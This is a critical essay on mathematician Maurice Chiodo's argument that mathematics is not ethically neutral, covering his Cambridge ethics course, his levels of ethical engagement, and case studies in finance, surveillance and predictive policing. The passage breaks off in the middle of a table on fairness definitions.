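# Maurice Chiodo's argument that mathematics is not ethically neutral

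## Who Maurice Chiodo is and what he claims

Maurice Chiodo is a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who argues that mathematics is not ethically neutral, and that the people who produce it share responsibility when their work does harm. He has made this case since 2015 in lectures, in the newsletters of mathematical societies and in guidance for industry, much of it with co-authors. His field, ethics in mathematics, is small and fairly new. It studies the moral questions that arise in researching, teaching and applying mathematics.

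Others had raised such questions before Chiodo, usually about one branch of mathematics. In *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?*, Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2021) refer to an oath for statisticians that William Freeman proposed in 1952. After the financial crisis of 2007–8, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott wrote an oath for people who build financial models. Phillip Rogaway published an essay on the moral character of cryptography in 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. Very few people had asked about mathematics as a whole, as Chiodo does. His broader claim needs much more defence than a code of conduct for modellers.

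### From a careers event to a research project

Chiodo trained in pure mathematics and holds doctorates from Melbourne and Cambridge, both on computable problems in algebra. His University of Cambridge profile page, *Maurice Chiodo*, describes the research as a study of how a little extra information can make an incomputable problem solvable. He was a postdoctoral researcher in the Cambridge mathematics faculty from 2015 to 2019, then a Fellow and teaching officer of King's College until 2023. He now works at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival.

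In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) traces his unease to his undergraduate years. He learned the equation that governs nuclear diffusion in a course and used it to calculate the minimum radius of a bomb. He found it strange that nobody then discussed the consequences of this knowledge.

In October 2015, Chiodo was a few weeks into his first Cambridge lecture course, on the theory of computation, when one of his lectures fell on the day of the faculty's careers event. He finished the mathematics, told the students they were free to go, and talked for another nine minutes. Nobody left. He told them that mathematicians make very powerful tools and should think about who they give them to. He also warned them about employers who say that if you don't do a job, someone else will. The students applauded. The following week, other lecturers asked him about the "25 minute talk"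 on ethics that their students had described, although he had never used the word "ethics".

He concluded that nobody was telling mathematics students about these things. Most colleagues showed no interest in a seminar series, so he developed one with Piers Bursill-Hall, who taught the history of mathematics at Cambridge for over forty years, and gave the first lecture on 22 April 2016. Students then founded the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society, which still hosts the course. The Ethics in Mathematics Project, which produces research papers and teaching material, began in 2018. Some biographies, such as the one in AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2024), say 2016, perhaps because they count from the first lectures. The *Primer* says 2018, and the abstract for *The Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Project launch* (2019), a talk by Chiodo and Bursill-Hall, describes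 the Project as one year old.

The first conference took place in Cambridge on 20 and 21 April 2018. A UNSW news item, *Jim Franklin invited to speak at world's first-ever conference on ethics* (2018), called it the first on the subject anywhere. Buell, who spoke there, writes in *What's the buzz?* (2018) that the participants included mathematicians, lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers, among them Turing Award winners and whistleblowers.

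### The case in print

The earliest statement of the argument is *Four Levels of Ethical Engagement*, a 2018 discussion paper by Chiodo and Bursill-Hall. That year Chiodo and Dennis Müller, a student who had joined the work in 2017, published a short version, *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement*, in SIAM News, a periodical for applied mathematicians. Two companion articles followed in the London Mathematical Society's newsletter in autumn 2019, and the European Mathematical Society reprinted both that December. *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics*, by Chiodo and Clifton, argues that mathematicians have to consider the effects of their work because managers and lawmakers cannot do it for them. *Teaching Ethics in Mathematics*, by Chiodo and Bursill-Hall, explains how to run a course on the subject.

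The later texts are more practical. *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (Chiodo and Müller, 2023) divides a project into ten "pillars", from deciding whether to begin, through data and modelling, to planning for emergencies. *A Field Guide to Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo and Müller, 2024) presents the subject to research mathematicians as a problem worth working on. The *Primer*, dated October 2026, is the longest of these works and contains Chiodo's write-up of the eight lectures of the Cambridge course, with their case studies and references.

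That course has run every autumn in its present form since 2018. It is optional and carries no credit, and because a student society hosts it, the faculty has no say over its content. Its structure is borrowed from logic, with early lectures using case studies to show that *there exist* ethical issues in mathematics and later ones arguing that *for all* mathematics there are ethical issues. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall acknowledge that no number of examples can prove the second statement. When students ask "Whose ethics?" they answer "Yours!", and they decline to teach ethical conclusions.

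In 2019 they wrote, incorrectly, that no one had taught the subject before. Buell and Piercey (2019), in *Ethics in Mathematics*, describe a course that James Franklin taught at the University of New South Wales, under a mid-1990s policy that required every undergraduate to study professional ethics. The course ended in 2012. Franklin spoke at the 2018 conference and later wrote the Hippocratic Oath paper with Müller and Chiodo.

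### What he opposes, and whom he is talking about

Chiodo argues against the neutrality view, which holds that mathematics has no ethical content and that only those who apply it are responsible for its effects. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall find two attitudes behind this view. One, which they call Platonism, regards mathematics as beyond ethics altogether. The other, exceptionalism, accepts that mathematics has social consequences but treats them as "not a mathematician's problem". A Platonist in this sense thinks there is nothing to answer for, while an exceptionalist may agree that something terrible has happened but blame the trader or minister who did it.

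Chiodo and Clifton acknowledge that mathematicians already argue about plagiarism, irregular publishing, diversity and access to the subject. They call these intrinsic ethical issues because they arise inside the mathematical community. Extrinsic ethical issues concern how that community and its work affect the rest of society, as when an analyst's software determines who gets a loan. Chiodo and Clifton think mathematics lags behind law, medicine and engineering on extrinsic issues.

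The two overlap in practice. Buell counted one person of colour and a handful of women at the 2018 conference, and several of them told her afterwards that the meeting seemed to value the social side of ethics less. Many speakers had discussed predictive policing, in which software helps decide where to send officers. Buell thought that a lesson on this topic could fail if the teacher left out race. Who gets into the profession is an intrinsic matter, but it affects which harms to outsiders its members notice. Chiodo seems to agree, since Buell reports him saying at the event that diversity "genuinely adds value to any decision-making process".

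Chiodo uses the word "mathematician" very broadly. Müller and colleagues apply it to anyone with a degree or training related to mathematics who uses those skills in everyday work. The *Primer* covers all "mathematically-powered technologies", and Chiodo and Müller address their manifesto to people who manage or influence mathematical work as well as those who do it. A software engineer who trains a machine-learning model therefore counts as a mathematician. This breadth is reasonable, because mathematics graduates go into many different jobs, few of which have "mathematician" in the title. But it also makes part of his case easier to argue, since hardly anyone would deny that a data scientist at an advertising firm faces ethical questions. Someone who proves theorems about prime numbers can accept this and still ask how it applies to her own work.

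### The levels of ethical engagement

Chiodo and Bursill-Hall sort mathematicians by what they do about ethical questions, on a scale from zero to four, where a higher number does not mean a better person. According to the *Primer*, the scale measures how far an activity takes mathematicians from their own mathematics, and people can jump between levels in any order.

Level 0 is the belief that there is no ethics in mathematics. In *Ethics in Mathematics*, a blog post for the Mathematical Association of America, Chiodo gives an example from his lectures. He asks students to compute the best route for an undersea oil pipe, an exercise he takes from the mathematician Bonnie Shulman, and then asks about a coral reef that might lie in the way. They reply that in that case it isn't a mathematics question, and say "we just do mathematics".

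At level 1, mathematicians recognise ethical issues in their own work and act on them. For example, a modeller might check that a dataset was lawfully gathered before fitting a model to it. Chiodo also puts whistleblowers such as Snowden at the far end of this level, because the scale measures distance from one's own work rather than courage, and a whistleblower is acting on what his own organisation does.

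Level 2 means speaking out to other mathematicians, as Chiodo does with his course. Level 3 means taking a seat at the tables of power, where people decide what mathematics to commission and how far to trust it. Cédric Villani, a Fields Medalist, did this when he ran for public office in France. In slides hosted by the Topos Institute (2023), Chiodo adds a level 3b for those who challenge the people already at the table.

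Level 4 is calling out the bad mathematics of others. Level 4a covers misuse by people without mathematical training. When an English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two children, partly on a paediatrician's faulty statistics, the Royal Statistical Society publicly objected, and Clark eventually went free. Level 4b covers work by trained mathematicians that may be technically sound but still harmful. Chiodo's example of someone calling out such work is Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who helped journalists understand and expose how the firm Cambridge Analytica targeted voters through social media.

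Chiodo and Müller conceded in SIAM News that the levels are "an artificial and simplistic construct". The scale works well enough as a list of things a worried mathematician might do, but it is weaker as a description of the profession. Chiodo says that most mathematicians are at level 0, but he bases this on what he and his colleagues have seen and heard, and offers no survey. He also calls level 1 "realising" that there are ethical issues inherent in mathematics, which assumes that such issues exist, and this is still in dispute. In *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?* (2025), a reply to the 2018 paper, the logician Kossak places himself at level 0. He cares about professional conduct and thinks that general ethics already covers whatever mathematicians face.

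### Three claims in one

Kossak also quotes the original definition of level 0, and it contains a revealing "or". It takes in those who think there is no ethics in mathematics, or who think the ethical consequences are not the mathematician's responsibility. Those are denials of two separate claims, and Chiodo's case contains a third besides:

1. Mathematics is not neutral.
2. Mathematical work causes harm.
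3. The people who make it share the responsibility for that harm.

Chiodo often makes all three claims together. In the *Primer*, for instance, he tells mathematicians who disclaim responsibility that the harms would not occur without them. This is a causal claim, which those mathematicians could accept while still denying responsibility.

Someone can accept the second claim without the first. They can think that a formula for pricing financial contracts is no more moral or immoral than the multiplication table, and still agree that traders who relied on it did enormous damage. The reverse is also possible. Perhaps taste, prestige and funding decide which theorems people try to prove, so that mathematics carries the values of those who make and pay for it. That wouldn't mean that any given paper on infinite groups had ever hurt anybody.

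The second claim doesn't imply the third either. Buell and Piercey report that at the 2018 conference Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, asked what a pure mathematician owes society for an application that nobody conceives of until 150 years after the work. Her theorem may well be among the causes of what happens, but it is hard to see how she could be to blame for it. Whether she is responsible also depends on what she could have foreseen and whether she had a real choice.

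The third claim also does not depend on the first. Suppose a statistician knowingly sells a rigged model to a fraudster. Someone who believes mathematics is neutral can still condemn him under the ordinary rule against helping people commit fraud.

The third claim is that mathematicians share responsibility, not that they carry all or even most of the blame. In Chiodo's view, makers, managers, users and lawmakers can all be responsible for the same harm, and none of them is excused by the others. Showing that a bank's directors behaved recklessly therefore does not refute the claim. A critic would have to show that the bank's mathematicians had no part in the harm that they could have foreseen or refused.

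The three claims therefore need different kinds of support. Case histories can establish the second, provided they show that the mathematics made a difference. No number of them would settle the first, because that dispute is largely about what "neutral" means and whether "mathematics" refers to the theorems or to the people proving them.

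## Why he denies that mathematics is neutral

A common defence of mathematics is that it has no uses to worry about. The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that relativity and quantum mechanics were then almost as "useless" as the theory of numbers. Within five years, physicists at Los Alamos had used quantum mechanics to build an atomic bomb. Chiodo quotes the passage to his students and says that Hardy categorically ruled out such developments. This is a little unfair, because Hardy added that time might change all this.

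Someone can accept that mathematics is useful and still think it is neutral. In its strongest form, the neutrality view holds that a theorem is true whoever uses it, and that only people and their actions can be good or bad. On this view, moral responsibility for the atomic bomb lies with the people who built and dropped it, and the equations they used were equally true for German and American physicists.

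Paul Ernest, in *A Dialogue on the Ethics of Mathematics* (2016), gives this view to a character called Absalom. Ernest, a philosopher of mathematics education, rejects the view but lets Absalom argue it well. Absalom concedes that applying mathematics, teaching it and belonging to the profession all raise ethical questions, but denies that pure mathematical knowledge does. He distinguishes the context of discovery, which is how people arrive at a result, from the context of justification, which is what makes the result correct. Ambition and money are part of discovery, while a proof is part of justification and can be checked without knowing who wrote it or why. When his opponent Consuela argues that mathematical knowledge is ethical because a social practice produced it, Absalom asks whether knowledge carries obligations and calls her inference a non sequitur.

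People often combine this view with the idea that mathematicians can do research without considering any ethical or socio-political issues. Skovsmose (2024) discusses this idea in *Formalism, structuralism, and the doctrine of neutrality*. He attributes its fullest defence to the logical positivists, philosophers who identified mathematics with pure formal structure and thought that mathematics guaranteed the neutrality of science as well. But the idea doesn't follow from Absalom's view, which is about theorems and leaves open what mathematicians ought to consider.

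Chiodo and Bursill-Hall conflate the two ideas in a passage Kossak quotes, where they compare mathematicians who call their subject value-free to arms merchants who say "Guns don't kill people; people kill people." That slogan is a poor excuse for selling a gun to a murderer, but only because selling is something a person does.

### Truth without meaning

In the sixth lecture of his Cambridge course, Chiodo offers the maxim "Mathematics on its own gives absolute truth, but with absolutely no meaning." People have to supply the meaning, and they do it with all their usual shortcomings. He asks the students what 2+3 is, and then how much money he has if he starts with $2 and earns another $3. They answer $5, because 2+3=5. But he pays about 30% tax on his earnings, so he keeps $2.10 of the $3 and has $4.10. He concludes that the absoluteness of abstract mathematics "quickly degrades in the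 hands of humans".

The example doesn't show this. It shows only that people can misapply arithmetic, which Absalom never denied. The students added the wrong quantities. The right sum, 2 + (0.7 × 3) = 4.10, is exactly as absolute as 2+3=5. If it weren't, Chiodo couldn't tell the students that they had made a mistake.

The argument behind the example has the same problem. It starts from the premise that a theorem alone is not about money or bombs. To use the theorem, somebody has to decide what the symbols stand for, and that decision can be careless or self-serving. The conclusion is that mathematics is not neutral. A defender of neutrality can accept the premises and still reject the conclusion. He may even use the first premise to support his own view, since the positivists thought mathematics was neutral partly because they took it to be pure form.

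The maxim works better as a warning about certainty, as a different example shows. *Mathematical Artifacts Have Politics* (Müller and Chiodo, 2023) adapts an exercise from a first-year Cambridge course. At 5:00 pm a detective at a crime scene finds a cup of tea at 40°C, and by 5:30 it has cooled to 30°C. When was the tea made? By Newton's law of cooling, the gap between the temperatures of the tea and the room shrinks by the same proportion in equal times. If the room is at 20°C, the gap has gone from 20 degrees to 10, so it halves every half hour. It was therefore 80 degrees at 4:00 pm, when the tea was at 100°C.

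But nobody measured the tea when it was fresh. If it started at 80°C, the answer becomes about 4:12. If it started at 100°C in a room at 15°C, the answer is about 3:48. The law is the same each time, but somebody's alibi could depend on which assumptions the mathematician picked. A jury that hears only "4:00 pm, according to the mathematics" won't know that she made any.

David Pritchard, a Strathclyde mathematician who runs ethics workshops for research students, makes the general point in *Mathematics and Ethics* (2026) that the legitimacy of mathematical reasoning "rubs off, without justification" on the assumptions people use to translate the world into mathematics. This is a good reason for modellers to state their assumptions prominently, but it gives no reason to think that Newton's law of cooling has a moral character.

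### The choices behind the theorems

Chiodo's second argument is about how people make mathematics rather than how they use it. He allows that abstract mathematics might contain objective truths, but says there is "no objectivity in the pursuit of mathematics". Mathematicians choose their problems according to what they like, what someone will pay for and what their colleagues will congratulate them on.

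Many mathematicians say they work for beauty and enjoyment, much as dancers do. Chiodo thinks this is a legitimate motive, but he asks why they don't then apply for arts funding. In Britain, the Arts and Humanities Research Council had a budget of £70 million for 2025–26, while the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had £640 million, over nine times as much. He argues that governments and companies pay for mathematics because they expect it to be useful eventually.

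The figures don't prove this, since the larger budget also covers engineering and the physical sciences. But the explanation is plausible, and it means that a mathematician's private motive doesn't determine what her work is for, because her funder may value it for codes even if she cares only about beauty.

People also decide what counts as a proof. Chiodo points out that mathematicians don't write most proofs in a formal system such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. They rely on one another's judgement, and journals have had to correct or withdraw many papers. He argues that rank and fear affect which statements mathematicians accept as true, and he asks his students whether, as young researchers looking for a job, they would publicly correct a Fields Medallist.

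In Ernest's dialogue, Consuela tries to extend this argument to mathematical knowledge itself. She says a claim becomes mathematical knowledge only when others can inspect the proof, so mathematics embodies the ethical values of openness and democracy. Absalom replies that a proof's purpose is to establish certainty, and that its openness to human readers is a by-product. His reply is fair, because a correct proof that its author keeps secret is undemocratic but still correct. Consuela would answer that nobody else yet *knows* the theorem. By the end, she thinks she and Absalom start from incompatible philosophies, neither of which anyone could falsify.

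Chiodo's remaining examples concern how mathematicians judge one another when they award part-marks or write references. He asks his students whether they would recommend someone for nuclear research in a country fighting their own. A lecturer who tries to stay impartial by writing a letter for everybody has still made an ethical choice. Chiodo calls this the "choosing not to choose" fallacy, a phrase he takes from Ernest. Ernest used it against the neutrality view as a whole, arguing that calling mathematics largely value-free already takes a position on values.

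The lecturer does commit the fallacy, because he thinks he has escaped judgement by treating everyone alike. The charge is less effective against Absalom, whose claim is about theorems. It could be true even if everyone who made it had a selfish reason, as some probably do. Braun, in *Neutrality, Ecofeminist Theory, and the Mathematical Analysis of Partisan Gerrymandering*, interprets the way mathematicians present their work, as more neutral or less, as a response to conflicts of interest and power dynamics. It is worth asking what a mathematician gains by calling her analysis of an electoral map neutral, but we can't judge from the answer whether the analysis is right.

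The same goes for motives in general, as one of Chiodo's own cases illustrates. Joi Ito, as director of the MIT Media Lab, accepted $525,000 in donations to the Lab from Jeffrey Epstein, already a convicted sex offender. Ito resigned when the details came out. Chiodo remarks that nobody questioned the validity or safety of the research Epstein funded. The wrong lay in taking the money and in the respectability this gave Epstein, and the source of the money didn't make any result false.

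Chiodo can accept all of this. He writes that "What is true does not change", so he must be arguing about the practice of mathematics, although the title of this part of the *Primer*, "The (fake) objectivity, purity and neutrality of mathematics", suggests a broader claim. Pritchard notes that the word "mathematics" can refer to a set of activities, a body of knowledge or a community, and that people get frustrated when they use it at cross purposes. The argument from choice refutes the claim that the activity is neutral, though it doesn't bear on the neutrality of the body of knowledge. This matters because a student who says "we just do mathematics" is talking about the activity.

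### Whether "2+3=5" has politics

Müller and Chiodo try to extend the conclusion from the activity of mathematics to its products. They define a mathematical artifact as whatever a person or machine produces by performing a mathematical task. Building on Langdon Winner's essay on engineering, *Do artifacts have politics?*, they argue that every mathematical artifact has politics too.

They begin with two assumptions from critical theory. The first defines politics as "any action involving or affecting you or someone else directly or indirectly", including effects on a person's values, norms, wishes or desires. The second is that everything a human or machine does is political, because it always affects somebody, is affected by somebody, or relates to somebody's values. They then observe that a finished proof may look inevitable but is full of its author's decisions. Those decisions are political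 because they reflect someone's needs or wishes, and so, they say, the product is political too.

They apply this even to "2+3=5". Whoever writes it uses one notation and one way of counting when others exist. In an exercise for students, they mention peoples who count "1, 2, 3, 4, many", and ask whether Peano's axioms, from which mathematicians construct the natural numbers, would feel natural to those peoples.

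Their more dramatic example is the equation for the diffusion of neutrons:

∂Φ/∂t = ((σ − 1)/τ) Φ + (λ²/3τ) ∇²Φ

Φ is the density of free neutrons, σ is the average number of neutrons that a fission releases, τ is the average time between fissions, and λ is the average distance a neutron travels before a nucleus absorbs it. The first term on the right describes growth, since each fission uses up one neutron and releases σ. The second describes neutrons spreading out, so that some escape through the surface. If the density falls to zero at the edge of a sphere of radius R, growth outruns escape, and the sphere can explode, only if R is greater than πλ/√(3(σ − 1)). Chiodo did a calculation of this kind as an undergraduate.

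Müller and Chiodo point out that the solution influenced the Second World War before anyone had built anything like a bomb, because it showed that the necessary mass of uranium was obtainable. This is a good example for them because the knowledge alone had an effect. But they also write that the equation had ambition "deeply embedded into it", which seems wrong, because the ambition belonged to physicists and governments. If uranium had released far fewer neutrons per fission, the same equation would have shown them that a bomb was out of reach.

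The general argument is weaker than the example. If every activity is political by assumption, then so is tying a shoelace, and we learn nothing about long division by calling it political. Defenders of neutrality never denied that doing mathematics affects people or reflects their wishes. Müller and Chiodo call their assumption "morally necessary" because without it there would be moral vacuums where people could do harm without being judged. But the assumption isn't necessary for that purpose, since Absalom can judge everything people do with mathematics and exempt only the theorems, which don't do anything.

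The premises also don't establish the conclusion. The definition covers actions, and an equation is not an action. Müller and Chiodo need a further premise, that a product takes on the politics of its making, and they don't argue for it. Suppose two people independently prove the same theorem, one under contract to a missile laboratory and the other to pass the time on a train. Müller and Chiodo might well say that the theorem has the politics of both, since they think that each artifact can have "a spectrum of politics" that depends on its circumstances. But if the politics change with the circumstances while the theorem stays the same, it is simpler to attribute the politics to the circumstances.

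The missing premise is more plausible for some artifacts than others. A program that scores loan applicants keeps applying its designer's decisions about what to count long after the designer has left. Those decisions are part of the program in a way that the missile contract is not part of the theorem. So the thesis has real content for models and software, but much less for pure mathematics, where the neutrality view was already strongest.

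Even if the thesis is true of everything, nothing follows about what mathematicians should do, as Müller and Chiodo acknowledge. They describe it as "at the same time, extremely benign and radical", benign because it doesn't imply that any artifact is good or bad, and radical because it undermines any belief in neutral artifacts. It is hard to see how it can be both if "political" keeps one meaning. In their wide sense of the word, the thesis is benign and close to trivial. It would be radical in a more ordinary sense, in which a political object favours some people over others, but they haven't shown that "2+3=5" does that. To derive a duty from the thesis, they would have to add that people must attend to the politics of what they make, and a defender of neutrality could ask them to argue for that too.

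### Judging acts and leaving facts alone

Roy Wagner, a historian and philosopher of mathematics at ETH Zurich, reaches a similar conclusion more carefully in *The Ethical Charge of Articulating Mathematics* (2023). He begins with a classroom exercise in which he gives students the statement that pure mathematics is ethically neutral and that ethical issues come up only when people apply it or organise research. He then replaces mathematics with physics, biology, engineering, anthropology, medicine and finally "murder science". Students generally find the statement less convincing as they go down the list. Some conclude instead that pure knowledge is neutral in every subject, and Wagner admits that murder science may just be forensics or criminology. The exercise makes it harder to claim neutrality for mathematics alone, but it doesn't refute the neutrality view.

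Chiodo argues that nobody can assert a piece of mathematics without relying on some framework. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, is something to prove in Euclid's geometry, but it is false on a sphere. A surveyor may treat it as a rule of the trade, and someone else may use it to define what "flat" means. Presenting one of these as the mathematical version promotes it over the others, which affects who gets the prestige, departments and budgets that mathematics has. In nineteenth-century Prussia, universities recast mathematics as a rigorous and autonomous subject. Institutions that needed practical training rebelled, and the resulting fight over who should teach what led to separate chairs of applied mathematics.

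Absalom would reply that once we specify the framework, the theorem is true or false regardless of anyone's budget. Wagner doesn't need to dispute this, because he makes ethical judgements only about what people do. He would judge making, selling, holding or shooting a gun, but not the gun itself. Similarly, he thinks deriving, applying or simply asserting a mathematical fact can be open to judgement, but the fact itself cannot. Even someone who believes in a single true mathematics can agree that organising universities around it is a choice.

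This claim is smaller than Müller and Chiodo's, and better. Wagner says that mathematics might be neutral if it had no special status and its definition had no influence on how people organised knowledge. On Müller and Chiodo's definition, nothing could be neutral. Wagner also concedes that most individual mathematicians have a negligible effect through the frameworks they choose. He compares this to the effect of travel on the climate, where one person's plans make almost no difference but a whole society's habits do.

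## How mathematical work causes harm: finance, surveillance, algorithms and AI

People use mathematics to make decisions, and some of those decisions harm others, whether or not theorems themselves are morally neutral. Chiodo supports this with a large collection of case studies. Most trace a harm to someone's decision, and the decision to an assumption in a mathematical model, though some lack one of these links. It also matters what the mathematicians could have known at the time, because wrong assumptions look careless in hindsight.

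### Mortgages that default together

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) starts with a pool of loans, usually mortgages. A bank divides the income from the pool into layers called tranches and sells them separately. The top tranche is paid first, and the bottom tranche takes the first losses. Chiodo explains that the owner of a tranche doesn't need any particular borrower to pay, as long as enough of them do. A pool of mediocre mortgages can therefore yield a top tranche that looks very safe.

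The top tranche's safety depends on whether the mortgages tend to default together. Suppose a pool contains two mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that both default is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose the two homeowners work at the same factory, so that if one defaults, the other's chance of default rises to 60%. The chance that both default is then 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, which is twelve times higher, even though each mortgage still has a 5% chance of default overall.

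The banks did not simply assume independence. They used a model that David Li published in 2000, the one-factor Gaussian copula, which gives each borrower a hidden score:

Xᵢ = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ

M is the state of the economy, Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. M and the Zᵢ are independent, and each follows the standard bell curve. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold, which is −1.645 for a 5% chance of default. A bad economy lowers everyone's score at once, so defaults cluster in this model.

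The model understates the risk of very unlikely defaults happening together. If ρ is 0.3, one default raises the other borrower's chance of defaulting from 5% to about 14%. For very safe borrowers, with a 0.1% chance each, one default raises the other's chance only to about 1.5%, and this figure shrinks towards zero as defaults get rarer. Statisticians call this zero tail dependence. Chiodo describes it as an assumption that unlikely defaults are uncorrelated, which isn't quite right, because the model still includes ordinary correlation. Chiodo and Clifton give the example of two houses on the same street, which can lose their value together however reliable their owners seemed.

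According to Chiodo, mathematicians at the banks tried out different boundaries between tranches, computed the risks, sent the results to the ratings agencies and looked for the division with the highest total price. The tranches sold for more than the mortgages had cost, producing an instant profit. Mortgage brokers learned that they could sell on almost any loan and lent to people who could not repay. Then house prices fell. Chiodo and Clifton put the resulting write-down of CDOs at $700 billion from 2007 to 2008. In the *Primer*, Chiodo gives $420 billion by 2007, out of $621 billion issued, and doesn't explain the change.

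The mathematicians could have known about this weakness in the bell curve's tails, because the statistician Masaaki Sibuya had proved it in 1960. But Chiodo and Clifton point out that people could apply the model with only an undergraduate's understanding of mathematics, although deriving it took a deep one. Chiodo concludes that "If we don't understand the derivation, then we can't know the limitations." That seems right, but the banks also had a reason not to look for a model with stronger tail dependence, since it would have made the top tranches look riskier and reduced the profit.

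Some modellers could have discovered their mistake without any mathematics. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British modellers advised that closing care homes to visitors would protect the residents. But agency staff kept moving between homes and carried the virus with them. Between 2 March and 12 June 2020, 66,112 care home residents died in England and Wales, and officials attributed 19,394 of those deaths to COVID-19. Chiodo quotes a BBC interview with Ian Hall, one of the mathematicians involved, who said that plenty of academics and policy makers could have told the modellers how connected the homes were to the community. When the interviewer asked why the modellers had thought the homes were shielded, Hall paused for twelve seconds and said, "We never checked." It is unclear how many lives a check would have saved, since the homes would still have needed staff.

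### Surveillance tools that change hands

Chiodo introduces surveillance with an exercise. Alice and Bob are exchanging encrypted messages, and a student discovers that an eavesdropper, Eve, can read them. Chiodo asks the class whom the student should tell, and they say Alice and Bob. When he adds that Eve works for the police and suspects the other two of a crime, the class decides to tell Eve. He then says that the country has a poor human rights record and that Alice and Bob may be dissidents, and the class changes its mind again. The mathematics is the same throughout, so the exercise illustrates dual use, which means that one piece of knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

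Chiodo's main real-world example comes from the documents that Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013. They described how the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners in four other countries collected a vast share of the world's calls, messages and internet traffic. The NSA employs more mathematicians than any other organisation in the United States, and a former director of its research wrote that these mathematicians were leading the way. Chiodo calls many of the details alleged and tells his students that no obvious ethical conclusion follows. He worries that a system for watching suspected terrorists can also be used to watch everyone else, and that the next government may choose different targets.

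People who build such tools also tend to assume that no one else will get hold of them. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA software for breaking into Windows computers. Criminals used it to make WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, and some British hospitals had to turn patients away. The NSA had known about the flaw in Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Chiodo calls such tools "Hard to make, easy to lose, and devastating if lost". The harm is well documented, and the NSA had foreseen it. But breaking into Windows is software engineering, so it counts as mathematical work only in Chiodo's broad sense of the term.

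Chiodo argues that later technology can make earlier mathematical work more harmful. In 2013 the NSA was finishing a data centre that could reportedly hold far more text than any group of people could read. Language models can now process that much text. The data centre's designers could not have predicted those models in detail, but they could have expected searching to get easier.

### Predictions that are hard to test

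If a model of gravity is bad, people soon find out because the rocket doesn't reach the moon. Chiodo and Clifton contrast this with predictions about people, which can change those people's lives and so destroy the evidence that the predictions were wrong. They say such predictions are not falsifiable, meaning that observation could not disprove them.

Their example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Durham, England, developed. It used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a suspect would commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or none in the next two years. The prediction helped determine whether police offered the suspect a place on Checkpoint, an alternative to prosecution. If the tool predicts a serious offence within 24 months, and partly for that reason the suspect goes to court and gets 25 months in prison, nobody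 will ever find out what he would have done had he stayed free.

This is a real problem, but Chiodo and Clifton overstate it. HART affected who could avoid prosecution, not the length of sentences, and many defendants never go to prison. Its designers could also test it on old cases whose outcomes they knew, but they couldn't observe how the same person would have behaved after the opposite decision. If a man completes Checkpoint and stays out of trouble, either the prediction was wrong or the programme worked. To find out which, the police would have to ignore the tool for a random sample of suspects, which is possible but needs its own ethical defence.

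Durham police had stopped using HART by the end of 2021. Chiodo and Clifton don't name anyone it harmed, so the case illustrates only a risk of harm.

COMPAS, a commercial program used in the United States to score defendants on their risk of reoffending, provides better evidence. One of its founders, Tim Brennan, said he had wanted to stay away from the courts, but judges came to use the scores in sentencing. Chiodo reports an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that scores from Broward County, Florida, correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS disputed the conclusion that the program was biased.

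PredPol, a program used to decide where police patrol, has a different fault. Its designers borrowed part of the model from seismology, where one earthquake makes others nearby more likely. Seismographs record earthquakes wherever they happen, but police mostly discover crime where they are already looking. Suppose two districts have equal crime and the police start with 60% of their patrols in one of them. About 60% of the crimes they discover will be in that district, and a program that sends officers where the most crime is recorded will then send even more there. Chiodo cites researchers who showed that PredPol can produce this kind of feedback loop, because its data include crimes discovered by officers as well as those reported by the public. The designers could have foreseen this, since they chose the data and knew what the program was for.

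### Cambridge Analytica and the votes of 2016

Cambridge Analytica was a political data firm that obtained data on some 87 million people through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people signed up, and Facebook's rules at the time let the app collect information about their friends too. The firm used machine learning to infer people's political preferences from their profiles, so that campaigns could show different adverts to different voters. Chiodo and Clifton object that outsiders can't scrutinise adverts they never see. A campaign can also disguise its purpose, for example by sending only its own supporters a neutral-looking reminder to vote.

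They also write that "it is thought" that such tactics influenced the US presidential election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union, both in 2016. The evidence for this is poor. In October 2020 the UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, reported that Cambridge Analytica had not been part of the referendum campaign, apart from some early enquiries about data belonging to the UK Independence Party. Her office found that the firm's methods were mostly standard and that some of its staff doubted how well they worked.

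In the United States the firm worked for Donald Trump's campaign. Chiodo quotes a journal article that judged the firm's contribution to the result "useful if not a critical" one, and argued that moving as few as 100,000 voters in a few states would be enough. That figure shows how few voters the campaign needed to persuade, but not whether the adverts persuaded them. Chiodo's most concrete example is a set of adverts on YouTube's home page that the campaign varied according to where visitors lived, which it could have done without psychological profiles.

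The invasion of privacy is much easier to establish. The US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had collected Facebook data deceptively, and fined Facebook $5 billion. The people who handled the data could have known that most of the 87 million people affected had never agreed to take part. Handling their data without consent was wrong even if the predictions were useless.

### Which kind of fairness?

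One response to cases like COMPAS is to define fairness mathematically and build programs that satisfy the definition. Chiodo is sceptical because several attractive definitions are incompatible with one another.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |

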